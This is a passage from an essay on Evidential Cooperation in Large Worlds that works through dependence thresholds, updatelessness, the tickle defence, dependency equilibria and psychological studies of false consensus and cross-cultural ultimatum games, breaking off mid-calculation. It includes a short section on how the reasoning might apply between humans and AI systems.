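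With *n* other players, C is better if 2*n*δ is more than 5, so the threshold is 5/(2*n*):

| Other players | Dependence needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | More than 1, so C never pays |
| 3 | 0.83 |
| 19 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000000025 |

ECL relies on the weak links at the bottom of this table. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents have no link to our decision to cooperate, and that our cooperating makes each of the rest only 1 per cent more likely to cooperate. If the rest number a billion, we should expect ten million more cooperators if we cooperate.

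A billion weak links almost certainly produce many extra cooperators, provided the links are mostly independent of one another, so relying on them is not a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Oesterheld illustrates this with a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. Nobody can say which balls are blue, but the box almost certainly contains quite a few.

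That proviso is doubtful. A dependence of 1 per cent could also mean a 1 per cent chance that all billion agents reason as she does and a 99 per cent chance that none do. The expected number of extra cooperators is the same, but she will almost certainly give up her $5 for nothing. Much of a human's uncertainty about alien minds is of this kind, because if she is wrong about how reasoning works in general, she is wrong about all of them at once.

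Nobody can measure dependence by watching the same two players repeatedly. If both always send C, the record contains no D to compare with, so it shows no correlation, however alike the players are. Dependence describes the beliefs of someone who doesn't yet know what either player will do.

### When the sign is unknown

With many players, even a slight dependence between choices has a large total effect, which can be positive or negative. Suppose a player with a billion others thinks δ is equally likely to be 0.001 or −0.001. Her C is evidence of a million extra Cs in the first case and a million fewer in the second. On average she expects no change in the number of other Cs, so choosing C just costs her $5. If δ were even slightly negative, having more players would strengthen the case against cooperating. The threshold for a billion players is so close to zero that no one could estimate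 δ accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

Oesterheld has two answers. The first is that negative dependence is implausible. Suppose you think that 0.1 per cent of the evolved agents who have considered ECL decide to cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, chosen at random, did so. You would naturally raise your estimate a little, whereas negative dependence would require you to lower it. A few agents may reason as humans do and then do the opposite, but there is no obvious reason why evolution would favour them.

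His second answer is that, mathematically, not everyone can be the opposite of everyone else. If a second player always does the opposite of the first, and a third always does the opposite of the second, then the third does the same as the first. Oesterheld works out the lower limit for a group of any size. In terms of dependence, for players who are all in the same position, sending C can be evidence of at most one fewer C among all the others combined, but of up to *n* more. With a billion other players, −0.001 is therefore far below what is possible for players in general, while 0.001 is possible.

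This removes the symmetry that the objection depends on, but the limit is an average over the whole group, so a player with unusual reasoning could still have a strongly negative link to the rest. The limit also covers only what others choose, not what their choices are worth to her. If half the agents linked to her used their cooperation to promote things she hates, the sign would again be unknown despite the limit.

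Oesterheld thinks an agent would not gain by rebuilding itself to do the opposite of everyone else, even though its own defection would then be a sign of their cooperation. If the agent has no link to the others, rebuilding gets it nothing that it couldn't get by defecting. If it does have a link, it should take its own decision to rebuild as a sign that the others are doing the same.

### Your own choice as a sample of one

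The value of δ depends on what the player already knows. Suppose she has no idea what share of people send C, so she treats every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and she regards herself and the others as ordinary members of the same population. The chance that any one person sends C is then 1/2. The chance that two people both do is the average of the squared share, which is 1/3. So if she sends C, the chance that another player does is 1/3 ÷ 1/2, or 2/3. If she sends D, the same reasoning gives 1/3. The difference between these two chances is δ, so δ is 1/3, well above the threshold of 0.13.

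The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended this kind of inference in 1989. Psychologists had found that people who make a given choice think it more common than people who make the other choice do, and they treated this as a bias, which they called the false consensus effect. Dawes argued that a difference between the two groups' estimates is just what good statistical reasoning would produce. Someone's own choice is a sample of one from the population, and a sample of one is better than none. It also points the right way more often than not, since most people belong to the majority. (Whether people lean on it too heavily is a separate matter.)

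The player's own choice tells her little about the next person's once she has seen many others choose. If she has already watched *s* other people, the dependence falls to 1/(*s* + 3), whatever those people chose. For example, after she sees a hundred people split evenly, the chance that the next person sends C is 52/103 if she sends C herself and 51/103 if she doesn't.

| Strangers she has watched | Dependence | What it is worth in the donation game |
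|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | $12.67 |
| 4 | 1/7 | $5.43 |
| 5 | 1/8 | $4.75 |
| 100 | 1/103 | $0.37 |

Watching five strangers play is enough to make D the better choice, even if all five cooperated.

Someone applying the argument to distant civilisations might treat her own decision as a sample of what intelligent beings decide. But then the decisions of all the other humans she knows about count too, so she already has a large sample, and her own decision adds one case to it. If other humans' decisions are no guide to what aliens do, it is hard to see why hers would be, unless she has a reason to think she is more like the aliens than her neighbours are.

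Even when the dependence is tiny, C can still be better for her on paper if there are enough other players. If she had watched all eight billion people on Earth choose, the dependence would be about one in eight billion, and C would still be better with more than twenty billion other players. But this result relies on the uniform starting assumption being accurate to ten decimal places, and nobody chose that assumption for its accuracy. Someone who started out more confident about the share of cooperators would get a smaller dependence from the same formula, as if she had already watched more people.

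### What players do when they know too much

The postal worker's forecast that eighteen of the nineteen others will defect brings δ close to 0, as a very large sample would, so the player changes her card to a D.

Oesterheld adds that the postal worker has been giving everyone similar forecasts. The other players each drew the same conclusion and defected, which is why the forecasts are right. A forecast that all the others had cooperated would also have led each player to defect, since sending D is still her best choice in that case. Each player would want the information if she alone could have it, but they all end up poorer because they all get it.

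People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported on students who played prisoner's dilemmas for money. When players learned that the other player had defected, 97 per cent defected. When they learned that the other player had cooperated, 84 per cent defected. When they didn't know the other player's choice, only 63 per cent defected.

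A wish to return favours can explain the gap between the 97 and 84 per cent defection rates, but it can't explain the 63 per cent rate among players who didn't know the other's choice. Those players still knew that the other had either cooperated or defected, so if they only wanted to reciprocate, they would defect at a rate between 84 and 97 per cent. Guilt about exploiting a cooperator can't explain the lower rate either, because guilt should be greatest when a player knows that the other has cooperated.

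An evidential reasoner would show the observed pattern, because her choice tells her something about the other player's only while she doesn't know what the other player chose. Shafir and Tversky preferred other explanations. One is that people who don't know the other player's choice don't work out what they would do in each case. If they knew the choice, whichever it was, they would easily see the reason to defect, but without that knowledge they see mainly that both players would do well if both cooperated. Shafir and Tversky also described "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's without really believing it can.

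These accounts all predict more cooperation under ignorance, so we can't use the percentages to tell which is right. You can forecast how many strangers will cooperate without knowing that, but you need to know it to judge how much a player can learn about their choices from her own. If those 37 per cent cooperated because they hadn't thought the problem through, a player who cooperates after long thought about decision theory has learned little about them from her own choice.

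Oesterheld's solution is for the postal worker to decide before reaching the post office. A player who commits to sending C whatever the forecast says has evidence that similar players have made the same commitment, and forecasts of defection then stop coming true. He recommends a general habit of doing, in any situation, what you would have committed to before you learned the facts. Decision theorists call this *updatelessness*.

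The habit can lose an agent money. In one thought experiment, a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, provided he predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average. But once the coin lands tails, an updateless agent pays $100 and gets nothing in return.

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden argues that a reasoner who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) would accept only part of this. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them in a game where paying $1 sends the other player $10. One available program always defects. The other is updateless, and two copies of it would almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is an even chance that Bob picks the updateless program, but that her own pick is no evidence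 of his. If she picks it too, it will cooperate, which will cost her $1 without making Bob's program any more likely to pay her. She therefore picks the defector, even though two updateless programs' choices would have been linked. Finnveden concludes that such a reasoner wants her later self to help the agents whose choices were linked to hers when she committed. Committing comes too late if she already knew too much by then.

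### The causal theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist can accept every number so far and still send D, because her card has no effect on the others. On this view, δ measures only how pleased a player should be to find herself sending C. David Lewis complained that someone who acts on δ is managing the news instead of trying to change what happens.

William MacAskill, Aron Vallinder and colleagues argued in 2021 that a player who is unsure which theory is right should often act on the evidential one, because far more is at stake under it in a large universe. In a donation game with a million other players and a dependence of 0.01, choosing C gains her $19,995 according to evidential theory and loses her $5 according to causal theory. Even if she gives evidential theory only a 10 per cent chance of being right and causal theory 90 per cent, the gain weighted by its probability is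 about $2,000, and the weighted loss is $4.50.

This assumes that dollars at stake under one theory can be compared with dollars at stake under the other. It also assumes a positive dependence between the player's choice and other agents' choices. If she expects as many agents to move against her as with her, C loses $5 under evidential theory too, and the wager gives her no reason to choose it.

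### Does knowing your own motives remove the evidence?

Another objection starts from a medical case. In Oesterheld's version, which he takes from Yudkowsky, a study finds that about 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with about 10 per cent of people who don't. A second study finds the cause. People with a certain gene tend to chew gum and also tend to get abscesses, and gum in fact protects them:

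| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Doesn't chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum is bad news because it suggests that a person has the gene, but it lowers her risk whether or not she has it. Evidential theory seems to imply that she shouldn't chew gum, which is plainly wrong.

Defenders of the theory, including the philosopher Ellery Eells, reply that the gene must work through something the person can notice, such as a craving for gum. Once she knows how strong her craving is, her choice gives her no further evidence about her genes, so she can chew. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the felt urge. Oesterheld compares it to a wet lawn, which is no longer a sign of rain once you know that the sprinkler has been on.

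The defence keeps evidential theory from leading to bad medical decisions, but it can also remove the reason to cooperate. Suppose the organiser of the donation game picks twenty people who are either all generous or all not, with equal probability. Generous people send C 80 per cent of the time and others 20 per cent. A player who doesn't know whether she is generous should think another player is 68 per cent likely to send C if she sends C herself, and 32 per cent likely if she sends D. The dependence is 0.36, so she should cooperate. But if she notices that she is generous, the chance is 80 per cent whatever she sends, so the dependence is 0 and she should send D.

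The same objection applies to Dawes's argument. Buresh used his own wavering to predict how Hofstadter's other friends would choose, so he had his evidence before he made his own choice, which was to defect.

Oesterheld answers that superrationality rests on a logical link between the players, not on a shared cause such as a gene. A player can know her temperament, tastes and first impulse without knowing what she will conclude, because she has to do the reasoning to find out. If the others are following the same procedure, she learns about their conclusions when she reaches her own.

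An agent therefore has to weigh the evidence before she finishes reasoning. Finnveden calculates that once it is settled that Alice chose C, the probability that she chose C is 1 whether or not Carol cooperates, so Carol's dependence with her is 0. An agent who includes her own final choice among the facts she starts from also gets a dependence of 0. He warns that agents who did this would predictably destroy their reason to help each other.

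Logical links are also hard to define. An agent using functional decision theory must ask what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different answer. For a program that in fact returns D, this means supposing a mathematical falsehood and asking which other mathematical facts would change with it. The paper that introduced the theory concedes that nobody knows how to work this out in general. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the question isn't well posed, so the theory can't be made precise.

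An evidential reasoner doesn't have to suppose anything false, because she works with her own uncertainty before she has finished thinking. But she still has to estimate the probability that a distant mind will reach C if she does, and there is no accepted method for this. Oesterheld suspects there is no simple rule either, and likens the problem to the old difficulty in Kant's ethics of saying which general principle a particular action falls under.

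### Whose choices go with yours?

Oesterheld thinks that people have good intuitions about how one person's choice is linked to another's. If Anna hurts her right arm and bandages it, nobody infers that Bob, who has hurt his left arm, will bandage his right one. People know why Anna bandaged that arm, and they expect others with the same reason to do the corresponding thing. An action taken for some reason is no evidence about agents who don't know or care about that reason. Someone who cooperates because she finds superrationality convincing learns nothing from her choice about nineteen players who make fun of it.

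This also explains why a player can't exempt himself. Dennis might like it to be rational for everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But he likes the rule because it benefits him, and the others have the same kind of reason to prefer rules that exempt them. If he follows his rule, he should expect Dana to follow hers and defect too.

If agents' choices are linked through their reasons for making them, the links may be strongest between agents who want the same things. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making that makes this plausible. He considers it a key reason to doubt that ECL should guide humans and early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences as well. He has since written that his scepticism "basically holds up".

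This objection still applies when there are many agents. Suppose a million agents share a predictor's values, another million have different values, and each agent can produce either 1 unit for its own values or 3 units for the other group's. If the predictor decides to help the other group, her decision is evidence that some agents with her values will do the same, and those agents will stop producing what she wants.

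| Dependence with agents who share her values | Dependence with the others | Units lost | Units gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 10,000 | 6,000 |

With a thousand times as many agents, every loss and gain would be a thousand times larger, so the losses in the second row would still outweigh the gains. When the groups are equal in size, the result depends on the ratio between the two dependences, which must be above 1/3 here because each favour gives the other side three times what the giver loses. Treutlein finds a condition of the same form in his model, which weighs the losses from compromises by agents of one's own type against the gains from compromises by everyone else.

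Oesterheld anticipated a version of the objection, in which people are linked only to near-copies of themselves. He is sceptical of it because he thinks agents with very different values can share a decision theory. That is a good answer to the claim that agents with different values aren't linked at all, but a weaker one to DiGiovanni, who claims only that their links are much weaker than links between agents with similar values. Two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in which arguments they look for and when they stop looking, and their values may well influence both.

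A LessWrong post, *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, adds that the conditions such links require are harder to meet than most people who think about them believe. According to the post, agents linked to a given human probably either share roughly her values, which leaves her nobody to trade with, or have values she can hardly predict, so she doesn't know what to give them. The post says everyone should assume this until solid evidence appears.

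These objections are weakest when an agent can help others a lot by giving up very little. In Oesterheld's example, someone can produce either 1 unit for her own goal or 100 for others. Helping would be a mistake only if her choice were at least a hundred times more weakly linked to the choices of agents with different values than to those of agents who share hers. If DiGiovanni is right that the links across values are weaker, but nobody knows by how much, ECL might still support favours that require giving up almost nothing, while offering little guidance on larger sacrifices.

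### Humans and AI systems

Humans and artificial minds differ in more than their values. A person deciding how to treat an AI is in a different situation from an AI deciding how to treat people, so it is unclear what would count as the two making the same choice.

In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden measures our link to a civilisation by a probability, *c*. With probability *c* the civilisation takes the action analogous to ours, and otherwise it acts independently of us. Suppose *c* is 0.1 and the civilisation would cooperate 30 per cent of the time when acting independently. It then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37 per cent, if we cooperate, and 27 per cent if we don't. The difference between these two probabilities is *c*. Finnveden sets *c* to zero for any civilisation that has no analogous action to take.

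*Asymmetric ECL* finds analogies between unlike agents by describing actions broadly. It counts "think thought X" and "decide what to do using algorithm Y" as actions. A human voter and an AI running a factory have few concrete options in common, but both can become more inclined to help value systems held by agents they are plausibly linked to. Broader descriptions make it easier to match one agent's action to another's, but they give less information about what the other agent will do.

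Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* suggests that, if such links exist, ECL could give people a reason to care about the values of misaligned AI systems, those whose goals differ from what their makers intended. The main practical lesson in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* is that any advanced AI people build should be cooperative towards other value systems, whether or not it is aligned.

A human's choice may also be evidence about an AI's choice without the reverse being true. An AI built on Earth can read about what people did before it existed, so its own choice gives it no further evidence about theirs. Those people had to act without knowing what the AI would do, and their choices may have given them some evidence about it.

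### One-way links and the search for evidence

Finnveden uses a three-player game to work out whom an agent should help when the links between choices run one way. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice has a dependence of 0.5 with Bob's, as does Bob's with Carol's and Carol's with Alice's, but there are no links in the other direction. He assumes that no player observes or predicts another's choice.

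Alice gains by helping Carol, whose choice is evidence about hers. The analogous act for Bob is to help Alice, so she expects 0.5 × $3 − $1, or 50 cents. If she instead helps Bob, whose choice hers is evidence about, the analogous act for him is to help Carol, and Alice gets nothing from that. Finnveden concludes that an evidential reasoner should benefit agents who see their choices as linked to hers, rather than agents whose choices she sees as linked to her own. By this rule, people have no evidential reason to help an AI that has already read about them, though they may have an ordinary reason if it rewards those who treated it well. An AI in another galaxy is a different case, because it can't look up what people did.

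He then lets the players investigate. Each link is really either complete or absent, with equal probability, and for 10 cents a player can find out about any one of them:

| Alice's policy | Her expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pay Carol without investigating | $0.50 |
| Find out whether her own choice is linked to Bob's, and pay Carol only if it is | $0.15 |
| Find out whether Carol's choice is linked to hers, and pay Carol only if it is | $0.90 |

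The second policy does badly, although it looks sensible. If Alice uses it and Bob's choice is linked to hers, he will check his own link to Carol, and half the time he will find none and send Alice nothing. Under the third policy, Bob checks whether Alice's choice is linked to his. He finds a link in exactly the cases where her policy is evidence of his, so she loses nothing she could have counted on. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says it still puzzles him.

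When both sides are in the same position, the advice is closer to common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, so paying is worthwhile only if the dependence between their choices is above 1/3. A test is equally likely to find that the dependence is 0.5 or 0.1. Without the test, they should assume 0.3, and each would lose 10 cents on average by paying. If both take the test and pay only when the result is 0.5, each gains 25 cents on average before the cost of the test, so the test is worth taking if it costs each of them less than that.

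It is easier to say what such a test is worth than what it would involve. Finnveden gives two possibilities. Alice could find out which of several known procedures Bob uses, but this is impossible if Bob is beyond the horizon. The other possibility is philosophical. Alice may have all the facts about Bob that she will ever get and still be unsure what they imply about the link between her and Bob, so the "test" is to think harder about it. Finnveden warns that ordinary probability theory is poorly suited to this kind of uncertainty.

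### Beliefs about dependence that make themselves true

Agents' beliefs about how their decisions are linked can also help create those links. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) bases his theory on *self-confirming linkings*, his term for beliefs about how agents' decisions are related that are true if the agents hold them. For example, two similar players who both believe they will choose alike will both cooperate for that reason, which makes their belief true.

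Game theorists can study such beliefs using *dependency equilibria*, an idea Treutlein takes from a 2007 paper by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to every combination of the players' choices and, unlike an ordinary equilibrium, allows those choices to be correlated. Any option a player takes with positive probability must be at least as good for her as every other option, where each option is judged by what she should expect the others to do if she takes it.

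Take the game from Oesterheld's interview with Filan, where C gives the other player $3 and D gives the player herself $1. It has several dependency equilibria, including these:

| | Both send C | Both send D | Only the first sends C | Only the second sends C | Value of C | Value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $3 | $1 |
| Mixture | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | $2 | $2 |
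| Defection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $1 |

In the mixture, the other player sends C with probability 2/3 if she sends C and 1/3 if she sends D. C is therefore worth 3 × 2/3 = 2 and D is worth 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2, so she has no reason to prefer either. The player with no idea about the share of cooperators arrived at the same probabilities earlier. In this game, her dependence of 1/3 is exactly at the threshold.

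In the first row, both players are certain to send C, so there is no fact about what the other player does when one sends D. Spohn's definition handles this by giving every combination a positive probability, then letting the probabilities of those that include D shrink to zero. If "both send D" shrinks more slowly than the combinations in which only one player sends C, a player who sends D should expect the other to have sent D too, and D is worth $1. If the choices stay independent as the probabilities shrink, D is worth $4 and both sending C is no longer an equilibrium.

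No dependency equilibrium has one player certain to send C and the other certain to send D, because the player sending C would get nothing, and she would always get at least $1 by sending D. But Treutlein, extending a result of Spohn's, proves that any outcome that improves on an ordinary equilibrium for some players without making anyone worse off is a dependency equilibrium. His preferred compromise for ECL, the Nash bargaining solution, is therefore a dependency equilibrium if the players measure their gains from an ordinary equilibrium, and so are many compromises he rejects. If the players' choices are independent, the only dependency equilibria are ordinary ones.

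Two civilisations could therefore cooperate while believing their choices are strongly linked, or defect while believing they aren't linked at all, and their beliefs would be correct in either case. A predictor can use the theory to check whether a set of beliefs about dependence is consistent with what the agents do, but not to find out which of these beliefs her counterpart holds.

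## Checking a prediction whose outcome will never be seen

Someone who predicts a counterpart they can never observe gets no feedback on whether the prediction was right. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out every day whether it rained. If it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which she gave a 70 per cent chance, her method works, and if it doesn't, she can change it.

She can still test parts of her method by trying it on strangers whose behaviour she will later observe, changing her assumptions to see whether her conclusion changes, and comparing her answer with those from other methods. These tests can't show that her prediction is right, but they can show that she had no good reason to believe it.

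### Practising on strangers

Suppose a predictor thinks she can correctly guess, about 40 per cent of the time, what a stranger would most like someone to do for them. She can test this by writing down her guesses about people she has never met and then asking them. For the test to be fair, somebody else should choose the people, because she might choose people like herself, and she should make every guess before she sees any answers.

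She also needs about 200 people to distinguish an accuracy of 40 per cent from one of 33 per cent with reasonable confidence. In the calculation below, that small difference determines whether the effort helps a counterpart or is wasted.

She learns more from failing such a test than from passing it. If she can't predict people in the next town, she has no reason to trust her method in another galaxy. If she can, she still doesn't know how much of her success came from things that only humans share.

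### Predicting strangers from yourself

The easiest method is to ask what you would do yourself, and psychologists have often tested it. In the last of four studies in Ross, Greene and House's *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), an experimenter asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse and still get their course credit, and 60 per cent agreed. Those who agreed guessed on average that 62.2 per cent of students would agree, while those who refused guessed 33.0 per cent.

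The first guess looks very accurate, but it is an average over the two signs, and the errors for each sign partly cancel. The table shows the two signs separately, along with three imaginary situations from the first study, in which students only said what they would do:

| Choice | Share who chose it | Guess of those who chose it | Guess of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear "Eat at Joe's" | 70% | 61% | 43% |
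| Wear "Repent" | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Let a supermarket use a film of you in an advertisement | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay a speeding fine instead of contesting it | 46% | 72% | 52% |

In every row, people who made a choice thought it was more common than the others did. As Dawes argued, that isn't necessarily a mistake. Students in the majority were much closer to the truth than those in the minority about "Eat at Joe's", the term paper and the fine. On the supermarket film, the two groups were about equally far off. But a predictor who has seen nobody else choose can't tell whether she is in the majority.

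Ross and colleagues also asked students to describe themselves and estimate how many other students fitted the same description. On 32 of 34 questions, students who gave an answer made a higher estimate of how common it was than students who gave the opposite answer. One question was whether anyone would discover extraterrestrial life by 2000. The effect was weakest for everyday activities such as playing tennis, perhaps because students, unlike a predictor who cannot observe her counterpart, can see how many others play.

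*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) adds that the effect tends to be larger when people can interpret the options in different ways. This is a problem when predicting whether distant agents will "cooperate" or "help", since these words could describe many different actions.

### Separating sound inference from projection

To find out whether people lean on their own case too much, Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, look at a person's errors over many questions. Suppose 70 per cent of filmgoers like actor A, 70 per cent like B, 30 per cent like C and 30 per cent like D. A woman likes A, B and C but not D. If she knows nothing else, she should guess that the three she likes are more popular than D. But she could do this cautiously or boldly:

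| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who like the actor | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Cautious guess | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Bold guess | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Both sets of guesses rank the actors in the same order, but in the bold set she overestimates everyone she likes and underestimates the one she doesn't. If someone's errors follow her preferences like this over many questions, she is projecting more than the evidence justifies.

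Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, and later how many people in general would agree with each. The students' errors tended to lean toward their own answers, with an average correlation of 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some students read an explanation of this bias and a request to avoid it, some saw the correct figure after each guess, and some got both. None of this reliably reduced the bias.

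In another of their experiments, the bias persisted even when students knew the answers of twenty randomly chosen people, who had all given the same answer. The formula in the previous section implies that a person's own answer should then change her estimate by only about four percentage points.

This limits what a predictor can gain from practising on strangers. She may learn from practice that she projects too much and still do it, so she may do better to measure her average error and correct her predictions for it afterwards.

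The correction for predictions about humans might not work for predictions about aliens. An earlier study by Krueger and a colleague found this excess projection when people judged the general population or their own sex, but not when they judged the other sex. A predictor might therefore project too much if she thinks of distant agents as "reasoners like me", and less if she thinks of them as aliens. The agents are the same in either case, so if her forecast changes with the description, it depends partly on something unrelated to the agents.

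### Do people act on expected similarity?

In 2009, the psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that people decide whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma partly by judging how likely the other player is to make the same choice. As *The Role of Perceived Similarity in Social Dilemmas*, a University of Delaware thesis, summarises his hypothesis, cooperation becomes more likely as this perceived similarity rises and as the game's *similarity threshold* falls. The threshold is

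(*T* − *S*) ÷ (*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*).

A player gets *R* if both cooperate, *P* if both defect, *T* if only she defects and *S* if only she cooperates. With the payoffs in Hofstadter's original game, she should cooperate if she thinks the chance that the other player will make the same choice as her is higher than 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71.

Fischer and Savranevski (2023), in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, let pairs of strangers meet briefly before playing a single round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 0.61, 73.6 per cent cooperated, compared with 43.5 per cent in one with a threshold of 0.83. This fits the hypothesis, but people might also cooperate more in the first game because its payoffs make cooperation less risky. The players had also met, so they weren't predicting someone they had never observed.

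The cooperation rates also don't show whether the players judged similarity correctly. If 73.6 per cent of people cooperate, two people drawn at random will make the same choice about 61 per cent of the time, even if their choices are unconnected. A predictor who counted matches could easily conclude that the two choices depend on each other when cooperation is just common.

A better test would use many pairs who seemed equally similar and compare how often the partners of cooperators and the partners of defectors cooperate. If 55 per cent of cooperators' partners cooperate and 45 per cent of defectors' partners do, the estimated dependence is the difference, 0.1. The tickle defence implies that even this figure may be too high for a player who already knows her own inclinations.

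### From students to fifteen small societies

Economists can use the *ultimatum game* to test how well predictions about one population hold for another. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this should offer as little as possible.

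Students don't play this way. Their average offer is usually between 40 and 45 per cent, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Researchers found much the same in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta. Anyone who had predicted the later results from the earlier ones would have been right each time and might have concluded that people everywhere play like this.

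The anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers offered only 26 per cent of the money on average, and responders refused just one of 21 offers. Henrich (2000) wrote that if others could replicate the result, economists would have to reconsider the assumption that all humans make economic decisions in the same way.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, report what happened when field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to one another and played once, for at least a day's wages in most places. Average offers ranged from about 25 to 57 per cent, and refusals varied even more:

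| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |

Students are a fairly good guide to the offers. A prediction that the average offer would be 42.5 per cent in every society would have been off by about 7 percentage points on average, and by more than 10 in only three of the fifteen. A prediction of offers near zero, based on the theory that everybody maximises their own money, would have been off by about 39 points.

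The theory predicted refusals better in these societies than it had among students. Henrich and colleagues found that responders in about half the societies behaved roughly as it predicts, although in some of those societies nobody made a low offer for them to refuse. Some Au and Gnau players refused offers of more than half, which neither the theory nor the student results would have suggested.

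A prediction that is accurate on average can also be poor for individuals. In a related game, each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and shares out equally. Students in Michigan put in 43 per cent on average, and the Tsimane, who played a slightly different version, put in 54 per cent. But 59 per cent of the students contributed either everything or nothing, compared with about 6 per cent of the Tsimane. A predictor who expected Tsimane players to contribute everything or nothing, as most students did, would have been wrong about most of the Tsimane.

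Henrich and colleagues explain much of the variation in offers by how much people trade in markets and how much their livelihood depends on working with others outside the family. Individual traits such as age, sex and wealth didn't consistently explain it. A theory like this could help predict offers in a sixteenth society if somebody knows how its people make a living, but nobody knows that about a civilisation beyond the horizon. The researchers found the pattern after seeing the results, so correctly predicting offers in new societies would be better evidence for it.

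Predictions based on students failed badly in some of the fifteen societies, even though people in all fifteen have far more in common with a Stanford student than a counterpart in another galaxy would.

### Comparing methods

A predictor can also check whether different methods agree. Suppose two methods each give the right answer to a yes-or-no question 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 49 per cent of the time and both are wrong 9 per cent of the time, so an answer on which they agree is right about 84 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70 per cent.

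Averaging the Stanford guesses would have helped on the supermarket film, where one group guessed too high and the other too low. But no average could have reached the right figure for the speeding fine, because both groups guessed too high.

The same danger exists for predictions about distant agents. A predictor might consult her own reactions, surveys of human values and a theory of evolution, and find that all three suggest these agents are kind. But she is a human who answers much as survey participants do, and biologists developed the theory to explain life on Earth. The three methods share a good deal of evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

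### One calculation from start to finish

Suppose a predictor can do something that many distant agents would value, and it costs her 1 unit. She pays this once, however many counterparts there are. For each possible counterpart, she estimates that:

- it exists and is of the right kind with probability 0.5
- its choice has a dependence of 0.1 with hers, so her helping makes it 10 percentage points more likely to help her in return
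- it reads her values correctly with probability 0.4
- its help is worth 10 units to her if it has read them correctly, and nothing if it hasn't.

The expected return from each possible counterpart is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.2.

Five of them would only repay her cost, so she needs more than five.

Now suppose that a counterpart that misreads her values does her harm worth 5 units. For example, it might fill its galaxy with something it thinks she likes and in fact she hates. The return becomes

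0.5 × 0.1 × (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5) = 0.05,

and she needs more than twenty counterparts. The result is very sensitive to how often they read her correctly:

| Chance of a correct reading | Return if a misreading is harmless | Return if a misreading costs her 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 35% | 0.175 | 0.0125 |
| 30% | 0.15 | −0.025 |
| 10% | 0.05 | −0.175 |

In the last column, the return is zero when the chance is one third and negative below that. With a thousand possible counterparts, she gains a net 11.5 units at a 35 per cent chance and loses 26 at 30 per cent, and the loss grows with the number of counterparts.

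The other estimates matter less. If she halves the probability of existence or the dependence, she needs twice as many counterparts, but in a universe with billions of them that doesn't change her decision. The accuracy of the readings, the harm from a misreading, or a negative dependence could reverse it.

Accuracy is also the estimate she is least able to check, because she can't ask a counterpart what it thinks she wants. The best she can do is measure how well she judges what strangers on Earth want, allow for aliens being harder to judge, and assume that her counterparts are about as good at it as she is.

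### Steps that fail together

The calculation multiplies average figures, which gives the right answer only if the steps are unrelated. Suppose that half of the existing counterparts are closely related to her in their ways of thinking. Their dependence is 0.19, and they read her correctly 70 per cent of the time. For the other half, the figures are 0.01 and 10 per cent. The averages are still 0.1 and 40 per cent. But if the first half already want the same things as she does, she has nothing to trade with them. The other half bring the return down to

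0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.0025

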